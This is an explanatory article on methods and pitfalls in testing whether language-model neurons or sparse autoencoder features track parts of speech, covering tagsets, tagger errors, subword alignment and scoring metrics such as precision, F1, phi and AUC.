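# Linking parts of speech to neurons and sparse features in language models: methods and pitfalls

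## What it means to say that a neuron responds to nouns

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Inside the network, each piece becomes a long list of numbers. Researchers often find a number in this list that is higher for a recognisable kind of word, such as nouns, past-tense verbs, or determiners like *the* and *a*. They then call it a noun neuron or a determiner neuron. The evidence for these labels varies widely, from a glance at twenty example sentences to an experiment on the model's output. Parts of speech make a good test case because linguists defined them long before language models existed, which gives researchers an independent standard for checking the labels.

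### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces by splitting the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several subwords. For example, *unfathomable* might become *un*, *fath* and *omable*. Outside the Latin alphabet, the pieces can be even smaller. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a model in which a single Arabic letter could take up two tokens. Grammatical labels apply to words, but the model computes its numbers for each token, so a researcher has to match words to tokens before counting anything.

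In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a neuron takes the vector $x$ that reaches its layer at one token position and computes

$$h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights that training has fixed and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result, $h_i$, is the neuron's activation at that token. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 activations per neuron, and a claim about a noun neuron is a claim about that column of numbers.

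Some studies use "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of a network's hidden state, whose activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) shows a neuron with high positive values on third-person present verbs such as *supports* and strongly negative values on past-tense verbs. Anyone who looked only at its positive values would miss its response to the past tense.

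### Why one neuron often mixes several things

Bricken and colleagues found that one neuron in their small transformer responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. This works because most properties are absent from most tokens, so they rarely interfere with each other.

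Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Their example is a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on only in A, the model predicts the right token in A and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron comes on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron.

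Noun neurons can be hard to identify because a neuron may respond both to nouns and to something unrelated, and the examples that activate it most strongly may show only one of the two.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few active parts out of a large stock. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations:

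$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the pattern it contributes across the original neurons, and $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total of the $f_i$. The penalty pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token, and a feature "fires" when it is above zero.

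Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. Grammar plays no part in the training, so a person or another language model has to add a label such as "nouns" afterwards, usually by reading passages on which the feature fired.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines one occurrence of the word *growing*, on which four features fired. The two strongest captured the *-ing* form of *grow*, and the descriptions of the other two concern verbs about the passage of time and verbs to do with the body. Each of these descriptions is narrower than "verb". The example was chosen because it was unusually clean. On most tokens, more features fire, and some are hard to interpret.

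A neuron and an SAE feature each produce one number per token, so the same tests apply to both. We use "unit" to mean either one.

### Tags and tagsets

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, trace the traditional list of eight parts of speech to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC, which had noun, verb, pronoun, preposition, adverb, conjunction, participle and article. Annotators of modern text collections tag each word with the part of speech it has in its sentence. *Play*, for example, is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others (Levshina, 2023).

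A widely used set of part-of-speech tags comes from Universal Dependencies (UD), which Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020) describe as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently. UD's *Universal POS tags* lists 17 tags in three groups.

| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open classes | ADJ (adjective), ADV (adverb), INTJ (interjection), NOUN, PROPN (proper noun), VERB |
| Closed classes | ADP (preposition or postposition), AUX (auxiliary), CCONJ (coordinating conjunction), DET (determiner), NUM (numeral), PART (particle), PRON (pronoun), SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) |
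| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbol), X (anything else) |

Nobody may add to the list of tags, and every word gets exactly one. Universal Dependencies' *Morphology* tells annotators to tag a word by its typical behaviour more than by its role in one odd sentence. For example, *yes* is still tagged INTJ (interjection) in "I am waiting for his 'yes'", although it stands where a noun would. The category DET (determiner) is a little wider than English speakers may expect. According to Universal Dependencies' *DET*, it includes adjective-like pronominal words as well as articles, and one noun may have more than one determiner.

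Other tagsets make finer distinctions. The Penn Treebank, a tagged collection of over 4.5 million words of American English, has 36 part-of-speech tags and 12 more for punctuation and currency signs. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz describe this as a simplification, because earlier English tagsets had between 87 and 197 tags. Six of the Penn tags cover verb forms: base form (VB), past tense (VBD), *-ing* form (VBG), past participle (VBN), third-person singular present (VBZ) and other present (VBP). The mapping files *universal pos tags*, which accompany a paper by Slav Petrov, Dipanjan Das and Ryan McDonald, reduce many tagsets to 12 coarser categories.

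Whether a unit appears to track a grammatical category can depend on the tagset. A unit that fires on every past-tense verb and nothing else matches Penn's VBD tag perfectly but UD's VERB tag only moderately well, because it misses all the present-tense forms. Penn also puts prepositions and most subordinating conjunctions under one tag, IN, where UD has ADP and SCONJ, so a neuron that fires only on IN words, and on all of them, would respond to words from two UD categories.

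### Open and closed classes

Open classes such as nouns gain new words all the time, while closed classes such as determiners have a small and nearly fixed membership. GUM is an English corpus with UD tags that mixes academic prose, blogs, news and other genres. For one edition of it, Grew's *Treebank Statistics* lists 19,077 determiner tokens but only 30 distinct forms (word types), compared with 38,904 noun tokens and 7,337 forms. An average determiner form therefore appears more than 600 times and an average noun form about five times.

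Those 30 forms differ widely in frequency. In a smaller edition of GUM, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* counts 17,332 determiners, of which 10,032 (58%) are *the*. The articles *the*, *a* and *an* together make up 83%.

### Three claims about one determiner neuron

Suppose a researcher sorts a unit's activations from high to low, sees only determiners on the first page, and calls the unit a determiner neuron. She could mean any of three things.

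**Association** means that the unit's activity is high on determiners more often than on other words. Counting can establish this. By the counts above, a unit that fires only on *the* would catch 58% of all determiners in GUM and almost never fire on a non-determiner. If it also fired on *a* and *an*, it would catch 83%. Most people would accept those figures as strong evidence for a determiner neuron, even though the unit may only be detecting three spellings.

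**Category.** The unit follows the grammatical category and not just particular words. One can test this with rarer determiners such as *every* and *another*, or with *that*, which is a determiner in "that dog barked", a pronoun in "I saw that" and a conjunction in "I know that dogs bark". In the GUM counts, lower-case *that* is a determiner in only 233 of 2,269 uses. A unit that follows the category should fire on those 233 and not on the rest, whereas a word detector would respond about equally to all 2,269.

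*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron with its highest values on *announced*, *whispered*, *said* and *urged*. These are all verbs of speech, and the neuron's lowest values fall mainly on *is* and *are*, which the Penn tagset also counts as verbs. The neuron's high values therefore track a meaning rather than verbs in general, although a list of top examples would suggest a verb neuron.

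A unit is **used** if the model relies on it when predicting text. A unit can carry information that later layers don't use. Bricken and colleagues raise this worry about their own method because an SAE learns from recorded activations, so its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to how the network functions. To find out whether the model uses a unit, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating the unit (switching it off) and observing the output. A model should predict a noun or an adjective after *the*. If ablating the determiner neuron doesn't change those predictions, the test gives no evidence that the model needed the neuron there.

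A unit may also help predict the next word rather than represent the current one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a neuron that fires just before forms of *be*, whatever the language. A similar neuron for determiners would fire on the token before *the*, so comparing each activation with the part-of-speech tag of the same token could miss it.

Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a model might depend heavily on a unit that detects only the word *the*, in which case the model uses the unit even though the unit doesn't represent a grammatical category.

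### From neurons to sparse features

Most of the early work established associations. In 2018 Dalvi and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of network that preceded the transformer, on language modeling and on translation between English and French and from German to English. For each tag, they ranked the neurons by their weights in a simple classifier and counted how many of the top neurons made up 25% of the total weight. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons, while wh-adverbs such as *when*, end-of-sentence marks and German postpositions needed fewer than ten. They concluded that closed classes are concentrated in few neurons and open classes are spread over many.

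The 25% cutoff is a convention, and "sit in" somewhat overstates the case, because a lot of information about tags lies outside the top-ranked neurons. When the same team retrained the English part-of-speech classifier for the translation model on only the top-ranked tenth of neurons, it tagged 89.1% of words correctly. When they used only the bottom-ranked tenth, it tagged 80.6% correctly.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found the same pattern in later models, including BERT and XLNet, though its example of a closed class is interjections, which UD counts as open. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) repeats the contrast between articles and nouns, and reports that some neurons are associated with a single concept and others with several.

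From 2023, much of the attention moved from neurons to sparse features, for the reasons that Bricken and colleagues gave. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues for going back to neurons, and describes one that fires on plural nouns across languages. This is better evidence that a neuron responds to a category than any list of English words it fires on, since plural nouns in different languages often share no spelling.

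The closest successor to the 2018 study for SAE features is *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, by Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026). Using an SAE with 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B, they counted how many features are needed for 95% of a tag's tokens to activate at least one of them. The groups for all tags together contained 498 features, 12% of which served more than one tag. Features and tags did not match one to one. Closed classes again needed fewer features than open ones.

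Bondielli and colleagues interpret that last result cautiously, and the same caution applies to the 2018 finding. A few word detectors are enough to cover a class with a few unchanging forms, so finding a small group of units doesn't prove that the model has an abstract category. Results from their test sentences support this caution. The determiner features had a single activation value when the determiner was always *the*, and varied only when the sentences alternated between *a* or *an* and no article. The study covers one model, one layer and one SAE, but on this evidence the compactness of closed classes may reflect English vocabulary more than grammar inside the network.

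## Preparing the text, the tags and the alignment

Before counting how often a unit fires on nouns, a researcher has to choose a text, get part-of-speech tags for its words, and decide which of the model's activations correspond to each word. Papers often cover these choices in a paragraph, although each can change a unit's score considerably.

### Hand-annotated or automatically tagged text

One option is a treebank, a collection of sentences that people have annotated with grammatical information. Bondielli and colleagues chose GUM because it covers many genres and all 17 UD tags at a manageable size of 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens. Students at Georgetown University annotate it, according to *All Roads Lead to UD* (2019). According to *GENTLE* (Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues, 2023), the annotators supply Penn tags and the syntactic relations between words, and scripts derive the UD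 tags from these, so the UD tags are only partly hand-annotated.

Human annotators are also inconsistent. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* (1997) notes that the Wall Street Journal corpus tags participles such as *requested* in "the requested information" sometimes as verb forms and sometimes as adjectives, even in sentences with the same structure. A unit that responds the same way to all these participles will be marked wrong on some of them, whichever tag the researcher tests.

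The main drawback of a treebank is its small size. The training portion of GUM has 177,410 tokens, of which only 1,860 (about 1%) are interjections and 281 are symbols. A sparse feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 18 times in that text, too few for a reliable percentage.

The other option is to tag the text automatically. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text for training language models, and labelled the text with spaCy, a free language-processing library. Their sample was about 400 times the size of GUM. NLTK and Stanza are other common tools. *AMALGUM* (2020) is a web corpus labelled by a combination of four tagging models, two of them retrained on GUM. It still contains errors, but its makers aimed for much better quality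 than an off-the-shelf tagger gives.

The genre of the text also changes how common each tag is. Aoyama and colleagues count 1.3 nouns per verb in threat letters and 5.3 in course syllabuses, compared with an average of 2.4 in GUM. A unit that fired at random would therefore look more like a noun unit on syllabuses than on threat letters. Genre sometimes even changes what a tag covers, as in the syllabuses, where the tag X mostly marks bullet points.

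### How accurate the taggers are

Taggers are very accurate on the usual benchmarks. Explosion, the company behind spaCy, reports 98.13% accuracy on fine-grained tags in the model card for its transformer-based English pipeline, *en_core_web_trf*. A copy of the card for the large pipeline without a transformer, *en core web lg*, lists 97.35% on the same measure. The transformer pipeline's training data includes OntoNotes, a corpus made up mostly of edited print and transcribed speech.

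Accuracy falls on other kinds of text. Behzad and Zeldes (2020), in *A Cross-Genre Ensemble Approach to Robust Reddit Part of Speech Tagging*, took a tagger design that had scored 97.85% on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on Reddit posts. Trained on OntoNotes, it tagged 93.73% of tokens correctly. Training on a mix of web genres that included some Reddit raised this to 95.89%, but it still tagged only 53% of sentences without a mistake. The test set was small, at 2,966 tokens, and newer taggers may do better. Reddit writers drop subjects ("want to come?"), which makes it harder to tell a present-tense verb from a base form. They also write names in lower case and use swear words and stretched spellings such as *NANANANA*. The tagger labelled some of these interjections as proper nouns.

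Overall accuracy also hides how often taggers get difficult words wrong. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* (1998) estimates that 80% to 90% of words are easy, because they have only one possible tag or because the context leaves only one. If all the errors of a 98% accurate tagger fell on the remaining words, it would get 10% to 20% of those wrong. In *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, Elkahky, Webster and colleagues (2018) tested taggers on more than 30,000 difficult examples of words that can be nouns or verbs. Taggers that were within one percentage point of each other on the Wall Street Journal scored between 57% and 75% on these examples. Targeted training data and better word representations raised the strongest tagger's score to 89%. These results predate current taggers, so they suggest which kind of word to check but don't estimate today's error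 rate.

The error rate for one phrase can be much higher than the average suggests. The British National Corpus (BNC), a 100-million-word collection with part-of-speech tags, contains 278 instances of *going to work*. *Throwing fuel on the embers* (2016) reports that 274 of them are clear in context. *Work* is a noun in 88 of these, and the corpus tags 78 of them correctly. It is a verb in the other 186, and the corpus tags only 29 of those correctly. Judged by these tags, a unit that responded correctly to the verb *work* would appear wrong in most of these sentences.

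### What tagger errors do to a unit's score

Suppose a text contains 1,000 real interjections and a unit fires on all of them and nothing else. The tagger finds 800 of the 1,000 and wrongly labels 400 other words as interjections.

| | Tagged INTJ | Tagged as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Real interjections (unit fires) | 800 | 200 |
| Other words (unit silent) | 400 | all the rest |

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on tagged words, here 800/1,000 = 0.80. Recall is the share of tagged words on which the unit fires, here 800/1,200 = 0.67. Although the unit is perfect, these scores make it appear to miss a third of all interjections and fire on the wrong word a fifth of the time.

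The two kinds of tagger error swap places in the unit's score. The interjections that the tagger missed lower the unit's precision, and the words that it wrongly added lower the unit's recall. For an imperfect unit whose mistakes have nothing to do with the tagger's, a fair approximation for a rare tag is

$$\text{measured precision} \approx P \times r, \qquad \text{measured recall} \approx R \times p$$

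where $P$ and $R$ are the unit's true precision and recall, and $p$ and $r$ are the tagger's. With the tagger above, a unit with a true precision of 0.90 and a true recall of 0.70 would score about 0.72 and 0.47.

Tagging errors affect the scores for rare tags most. At the rate found in GUM, 100,000 tokens contain about 1,050 interjections, while a tagger with 98% accuracy makes 2,000 mistakes on the same text. If even a tenth of those mistakes involve interjections, the unit's score changes noticeably. The researcher therefore needs the tagger's precision and recall for the tag being studied, measured on text similar to the study's.

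Tagger errors can also make a unit look better than it is. A tagger that relies too much on capital letters will label some interjections written in all capitals as proper nouns. A neuron that responds to capital letters will fire on the same words, so each shared mistake counts as a success. Formulas that assume the tagger's errors are independent of the neuron's can't correct for this.

The best safeguard against tagging errors is to read examples. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) describes an audit of Stanza's tags and parses that found nine recurrent types of error. The researchers corrected the major ones and left doubtful cases out of their statistics. For a study of a single unit, such as one that seems to respond to interjections, it helps to read 100 firings on words without the tag and 100 tagged words on which the unit did not fire. If half of the supposed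 false alarms are real interjections, the problem lies with the tagger.

### Matching words to the model's tokens

The next step is to match each tagged word to the model's tokens. Language tools don't always divide text into the same words. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes that, in one corpus, NLTK keeps *search-engine* whole while Stanza splits it into three parts. The model's own tokenizer may split it in yet another way.

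A safe method is to give the model the original text and match by character position. If a word runs from character $t_{\text{start}}$ up to $t_{\text{end}}$, and a subword runs from $s$ up to $e$, the two overlap when

$$s < t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad e > t_{\text{start}}.$$

Bondielli and colleagues use this rule and then take the activations from the leftmost overlapping subword. This works for most words but can fail for contractions. UD treats *don't* as two words, *do* (AUX) and *n't* (PART). Suppose the model's tokenizer splits it into *don* and *'t*. Then *don* is the leftmost overlapping subword for both words, so the same activation counts once for an auxiliary and once for a particle. Leaving contractions out, or at least counting them separately, avoids this problem.

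When a word is split into several subwords, the researcher has to reduce each unit's activations on them to a single value. For example, if a tokenizer splits *unfathomable* into *un*, *fath* and *omable*, an imaginary unit A might have activations of 0, 0 and 6 on the three pieces, and an imaginary unit B might have 6, 0 and 0.

| Rule | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| First subword | 0 | 6 |
| Last subword | 6 | 0 |
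| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Highest value | 6 | 6 |

Unit A would miss this adjective under the first-subword rule, and unit B would miss it under the last-subword rule.

Bondielli and colleagues give two reasons for using the first subword. One is that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. This is true of single-token words, but their model, Llama-3-8B, processes text from left to right, so at the *un* of *unfathomable* it has no information about *fath* or *omable*. The same piece could begin *untie* (a verb), *unrest* (a noun) or *unless* (a conjunction). After the same preceding words, a unit has the same activation on *un* in each case. English also puts many clues to the part of speech at the end of a word. For example, *unfathomable* is an adjective and *unfathomably* an adverb. For split words, this reason therefore favours the last subword.

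A unit may still fire on the first piece because the preceding words make a part of speech likely. After "an almost", an adjective is likely whatever letters come next, so an adjective unit could already be active at *un*. It would be just as active there if the word turned out to be another part of speech.

The other reason is that averaging may dilute the signal. In the table, it lowers the activation of both units from 6 to 2. This doesn't matter if a study only counts whether an SAE feature fires, as the coverage measure of Bondielli and colleagues does. SAE features are never negative, so their average is above zero whenever at least one subword activates them, and averaging gives the same result as taking the highest value. Both rules give features more chances to fire on long words, which tends to favour open classes. For neurons that can take negative values, averaging can also cancel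 out a strong positive activation on one subword and a strong negative one on another.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) average the activations of each word's subwords. Their models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, are bidirectional, so each subword's activation can reflect the whole word. Averaging makes more sense there than in a left-to-right model, where only the last subword's activation can reflect the whole word.

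Neither rule suits every unit. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a particular string, and some near-duplicates among them differed in how they responded to it as a whole word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one. A neuron that responds only at the start of words would score poorly under the last-subword rule, even if it tracked the category well.

Bondielli and colleagues don't compare the rules, so the effect on their results is unknown. It may differ between tags, because determiners and pronouns are mostly short, common words that fit in one token, while names and rare nouns are more often split. The first-subword rule could therefore make open classes look more scattered than they are, and explain a little of the difference between open and closed classes. A simple check is to calculate each score three times: with the first subword, with the last subword,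 and with only single-token words. If the three scores agree, the choice of rule hardly matters for that unit.

### The tagger reads the whole sentence

Automatic taggers and human annotators usually use the words on both sides of a word to tag it. But a left-to-right model computes its activations at each token using only that token and the ones before it.

Sometimes the earlier words are enough to identify a word's part of speech. In "she read the book", *the* shows that *book* is a noun, and in "they want to book a room", *want to* points to a verb. The first word of a text has no earlier words to help. "Book a table for two" begins with a verb and "Book prices rose again" with a noun, but at *Book* the model has received the same input in both, so every unit must have the same activation on the two words.

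The word *that* is a harder case:

- "I know that dog." (determiner)
- "I know that dogs bark." (subordinating conjunction)
- "I know that." (pronoun)

Suppose a corpus has 100 texts beginning "I know that", and *that* is a conjunction in 70, a pronoun in 20 and a determiner in 10. The text up to *that* is identical in all of them, so a unit fires at that word in all 100 or in none. If it fires, its precision as a conjunction unit on these texts is 0.70, and no unit can do better. *Going to work* has the same problem, since only the words after *work* show whether it is a noun ("going to work by bus") or a verb ("going to work harder").

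A low score on ambiguous words is therefore weak evidence that a unit tracks word forms rather than categories, because the model may work out the category one token later. To check, researchers can look at activations on the next token, such as *dog* in "I know that dog", where it is clear that *that* is a determiner. They can also keep only the occurrences in which the earlier text settles the tag. For example, they could have a language model continue "I know that" ten times, tag the continuations, and drop the example unless *that* gets the same tag every time.

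In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used a filter of this kind to study the next word. They cut BNC sentences short and had GPT-4o-mini complete each one in ten ways. They kept a fragment only if the real next word and all ten predicted words had the same part of speech. This removed a large share of the fragments, which suggests that the earlier text often doesn't determine the next word's part of speech. Because the filter keeps only contexts in which the next word's part of speech is easy to predict, the results may not hold for ordinary text.

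Splitting a corpus into separate sentences makes the mismatch worse. It removes earlier context that might have determined the tag, and it puts the first word of every sentence at the first position of the input, where some units fire regardless of the word.

### The current word or the next one

To tell whether a unit that is active on *the* responds to the determiner or helps to predict a noun, the researcher can pair the same activations with different tags:

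| Token | Tag of this word | Tag of the next word |
|---|---|---|
| The | DET | ADJ |
| old | ADJ | NOUN |
| dog | NOUN | VERB |
| barked | VERB | PUNCT |

A unit that fires only on *dog* looks like a noun unit under the current-word tags in the first column. A unit that fires only on *old* looks like an adjective unit under those tags, but under the next-word tags in the second column it looks like a unit that predicts nouns. More sentences can show which interpretation is right. A unit that predicts nouns should also fire on *The* in "The dog barked" and on *likes* in "She likes dogs". Current-word tags would spread those firings over determiners, adjectives and verbs, so the unit would appear to fire at random.

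Bondielli and colleagues use the tag of the current word, and Saki Norouzi and colleagues use the tag of the next one. Both groups study parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, but they ask different questions, so their results don't conflict if a neuron appears in only one set.

The two questions also overlap because English word order links neighbouring tags. Nouns often follow determiners, so a unit that detects only *the* will score fairly well at predicting nouns. The useful cases are those that break this pattern, such as nouns with no determiner before them and determiners followed by an adjective.

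After Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fired when the previous token contained a comma, they shifted the labels in their tests for particular tokens by one place, so that each label described the previous token. This revealed many more neurons that responded to the previous token, which they would have missed with labels for the current token only. These neurons were most often in layers 4 to 6.

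Split words affect this choice too. At *un*, the model is predicting the next subword, *fath*, rather than the next word. Next-word tags should therefore go with the last subword, even if current-word tags go with the first.

### How fine the tags should be

Some distinctions between tags are hard for any unit to track. *Have* is an auxiliary (AUX) in "I have eaten" and a main verb (VERB) in "I have a dog", though both are VBP in the Penn tagset. After "I have", a left-to-right model doesn't yet have the context to distinguish the two uses, so a unit shouldn't be penalized for firing on both. *After* poses the same problem because it is an adposition (ADP) in "after the war" and a subordinating conjunction (SCONJ) in "after they left". Bondielli and colleagues suggest that such shared words help explain why their SCONJ features also fire on adpositions.

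In English, the PART tag covers *not*, the *to* of "to go" and the possessive *'s*, which have little in common. A unit that fires only on *not* may detect negation well and still have low recall for PART. INTJ is also mixed, and can include *like*, *well* and *God*, depending on how they are used.

Software settings can change the tags too. spaCy's English pipelines can derive the coarse tag from the fine one by rule, and spaCy's *Trained Models & Pipelines* says the result can improve if the sentence is parsed first. Turning the parser off to save time could therefore change which verbs count as auxiliaries. A paper should report the pipeline, its version and the components used.

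Saki Norouzi and colleagues keep only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and merge the BNC's separate noun tags into one class. A neuron that responds only to plural nouns would therefore look like a weak noun neuron in their data. It is better to score the fine-grained tags first and then merge them by a fixed rule.

Testing many tagsets carries its own risk, because each extra tag is another chance for a unit to match something by accident. GUM makes this easy, since *All Roads Lead to UD* lists Penn, TreeTagger and CLAWS5 tags for the same text. spaCy's transformer pipeline has 49 fine tags, so together with UD's 17 there are 66 labels to try. With three positions (the previous, current and next word) and three subword rules, this gives

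$$66 \times 3 \times 3 = 594$$

comparisons for a single unit. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a unit with no connection to grammar will produce about 30 apparent matches on average. A paper that reports only the best of them will seem to have found a grammatical unit.

The simplest protection against cherry-picking is to fix the tagset, the position and the subword rule before looking at any activations. A researcher who wants to explore can try every combination on one half of the documents, choose one, and report its score on the other half along with the number of combinations tried.

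## Scoring one unit against one tag

Once every word has a tag and an activation, a researcher can count how often the two occur together. In an invented text of 100,000 tokens, each a whole word, 17,000 are nouns. A sparse feature fires on 2,000 tokens, 1,500 of them nouns. Whether this looks like a noun feature depends heavily on the score used. Its precision is 75%, but its score on another measure is only slightly above chance.

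### Eight scores from four counts

If the feature counts as simply on or off, every token falls into one of four cells.

| | Noun | Other word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 1,500 ($a$) | 500 ($b$) | 2,000 |
| Feature silent | 15,500 ($c$) | 82,500 ($d$) | 98,000 |
| Total | 17,000 | 83,000 | 100,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four numbers.

| Score | Formula | Value here | Meaning |
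|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $a/(a+b)$ | 0.75 | share of firings that fall on nouns |
| Recall | $a/(a+c)$ | 0.088 | share of nouns on which the feature fires |
| F1 | $2a/(2a+b+c)$ | 0.16 | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $a/(a+b+c)$ | 0.086 | nouns with a firing, as a share of all tokens that are nouns or have a firing |
| Lift | precision ÷ base rate | 4.4 | how many times more common nouns are among the firings than in the text |
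| Phi coefficient | $\dfrac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$ | 0.22 | correlation between firing and being a noun |
| Difference in means | $\dfrac{a}{a+c}-\dfrac{b}{b+d}$ | 0.082 | how much more often the feature fires on nouns than on other words |
| On/off AUC | $\dfrac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{a}{a+c}+\dfrac{d}{b+d}\right)$ | 0.54 | chance of a higher activation on a noun than on another word, with ties counting half |

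The base rate of nouns is 17%, so a feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.17. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which is why it is only 0.16 here. IoU always ranks units in the same order as F1, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1), so reporting both adds little.

Phi is the Pearson correlation between two yes/no variables. It is 0 if firing has no connection with nouns and 1 if the feature fires on every noun and on nothing else. In a text this long, even a tiny phi can have a very low p-value, so a p-value can't replace a measure of strength.

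AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen noun has a higher activation than a randomly chosen non-noun, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means the noun always has the higher activation, and 0.5 is chance level. In this text, the feature is inactive on both words in 91% of such pairs, and these ties pull the AUC toward 0.5.

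Plain accuracy is missing from the table because it is nearly useless here. The feature agrees with the noun tag on 84% of tokens, but a feature that never fired would agree on 83%.

### Why the scores disagree

When the feature fires, the word is usually a noun, but the feature misses 91% of the nouns. A researcher needs precision, reported with the base rate, for claims about what a firing indicates about the current word, and recall for claims about how much of the category the feature covers. F1, IoU and phi are useful for ranking many units because a unit scores well on them only if its precision and recall are both reasonably high.

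Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. A feature that fires 2,000 times can fire on at most 2,000 of 17,000 nouns, so its recall can't exceed 0.12. Even if it fired only on nouns, its F1 would be 0.21 and its phi 0.32. A phi of 0.22 therefore looks weak against the usual maximum of 1 but fairly strong against 0.32, the maximum for a feature this sparse. We would expect a feature for some kind of noun, such as plurals or job titles, to have high precision and low recall.

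Lift also has a ceiling, which is higher for rarer categories. For nouns it is 1/0.17, or 5.9. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, a lift of more than 600. This feature's precision is only slightly higher than the noun feature's, so the difference in lift mostly reflects how much rarer Arabic script is than nouns.

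The names of the scores also vary between papers. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what is called precision here. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of negatives that a test correctly identifies, $d/(b+d)$, which is 0.994 for the noun feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) swap precision and recall in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, not the activity as a prediction of the label. Readers should check the formulas before comparing numbers across papers.

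Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores themselves. They collected 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label from earlier studies and standard statistics, and then deliberately damaged the labels. In one test they deleted half of the correct labels at random, so that the concept became too narrow. In the other they added labels that didn't belong, which made it too broad. A reliable score should fall clearly in both cases. The effect is easy to work out for an ideal feature that fires on all 17,000 nouns and nothing else:

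| Score | Correct tags | Half the noun tags deleted | 17,000 wrong noun tags added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Phi | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| On/off AUC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Deleting half the noun tags hardly changes the AUC, because the 8,500 nouns that lost their tag are few compared with the 83,000 other untagged words. For a tag that covers 1% of the text, the AUC would stay above 0.99. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. AUC and the difference in means failed, as did precision alone and recall alone.

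Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever score they prefer.

### Scores that use the size of the activation

The four counts treat an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 10. A footnote in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes this as a weakness of precision and recall. Several scores avoid it by using the activation values directly.

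The simplest score is the difference between the unit's average activation on nouns, $\mu_1$, and on other words, $\mu_0$. This depends on the unit's scale. If one neuron's activations are always ten times another's, its difference in means will be ten times larger too. Dividing by the spread of the activations removes this dependence, which is essentially what a correlation does.

In 2024 Gurnee and colleagues used a score based on variance, the average squared distance of a unit's activations from their mean. They asked how much of a neuron's variance disappears once one knows whether each token has a given label:

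$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

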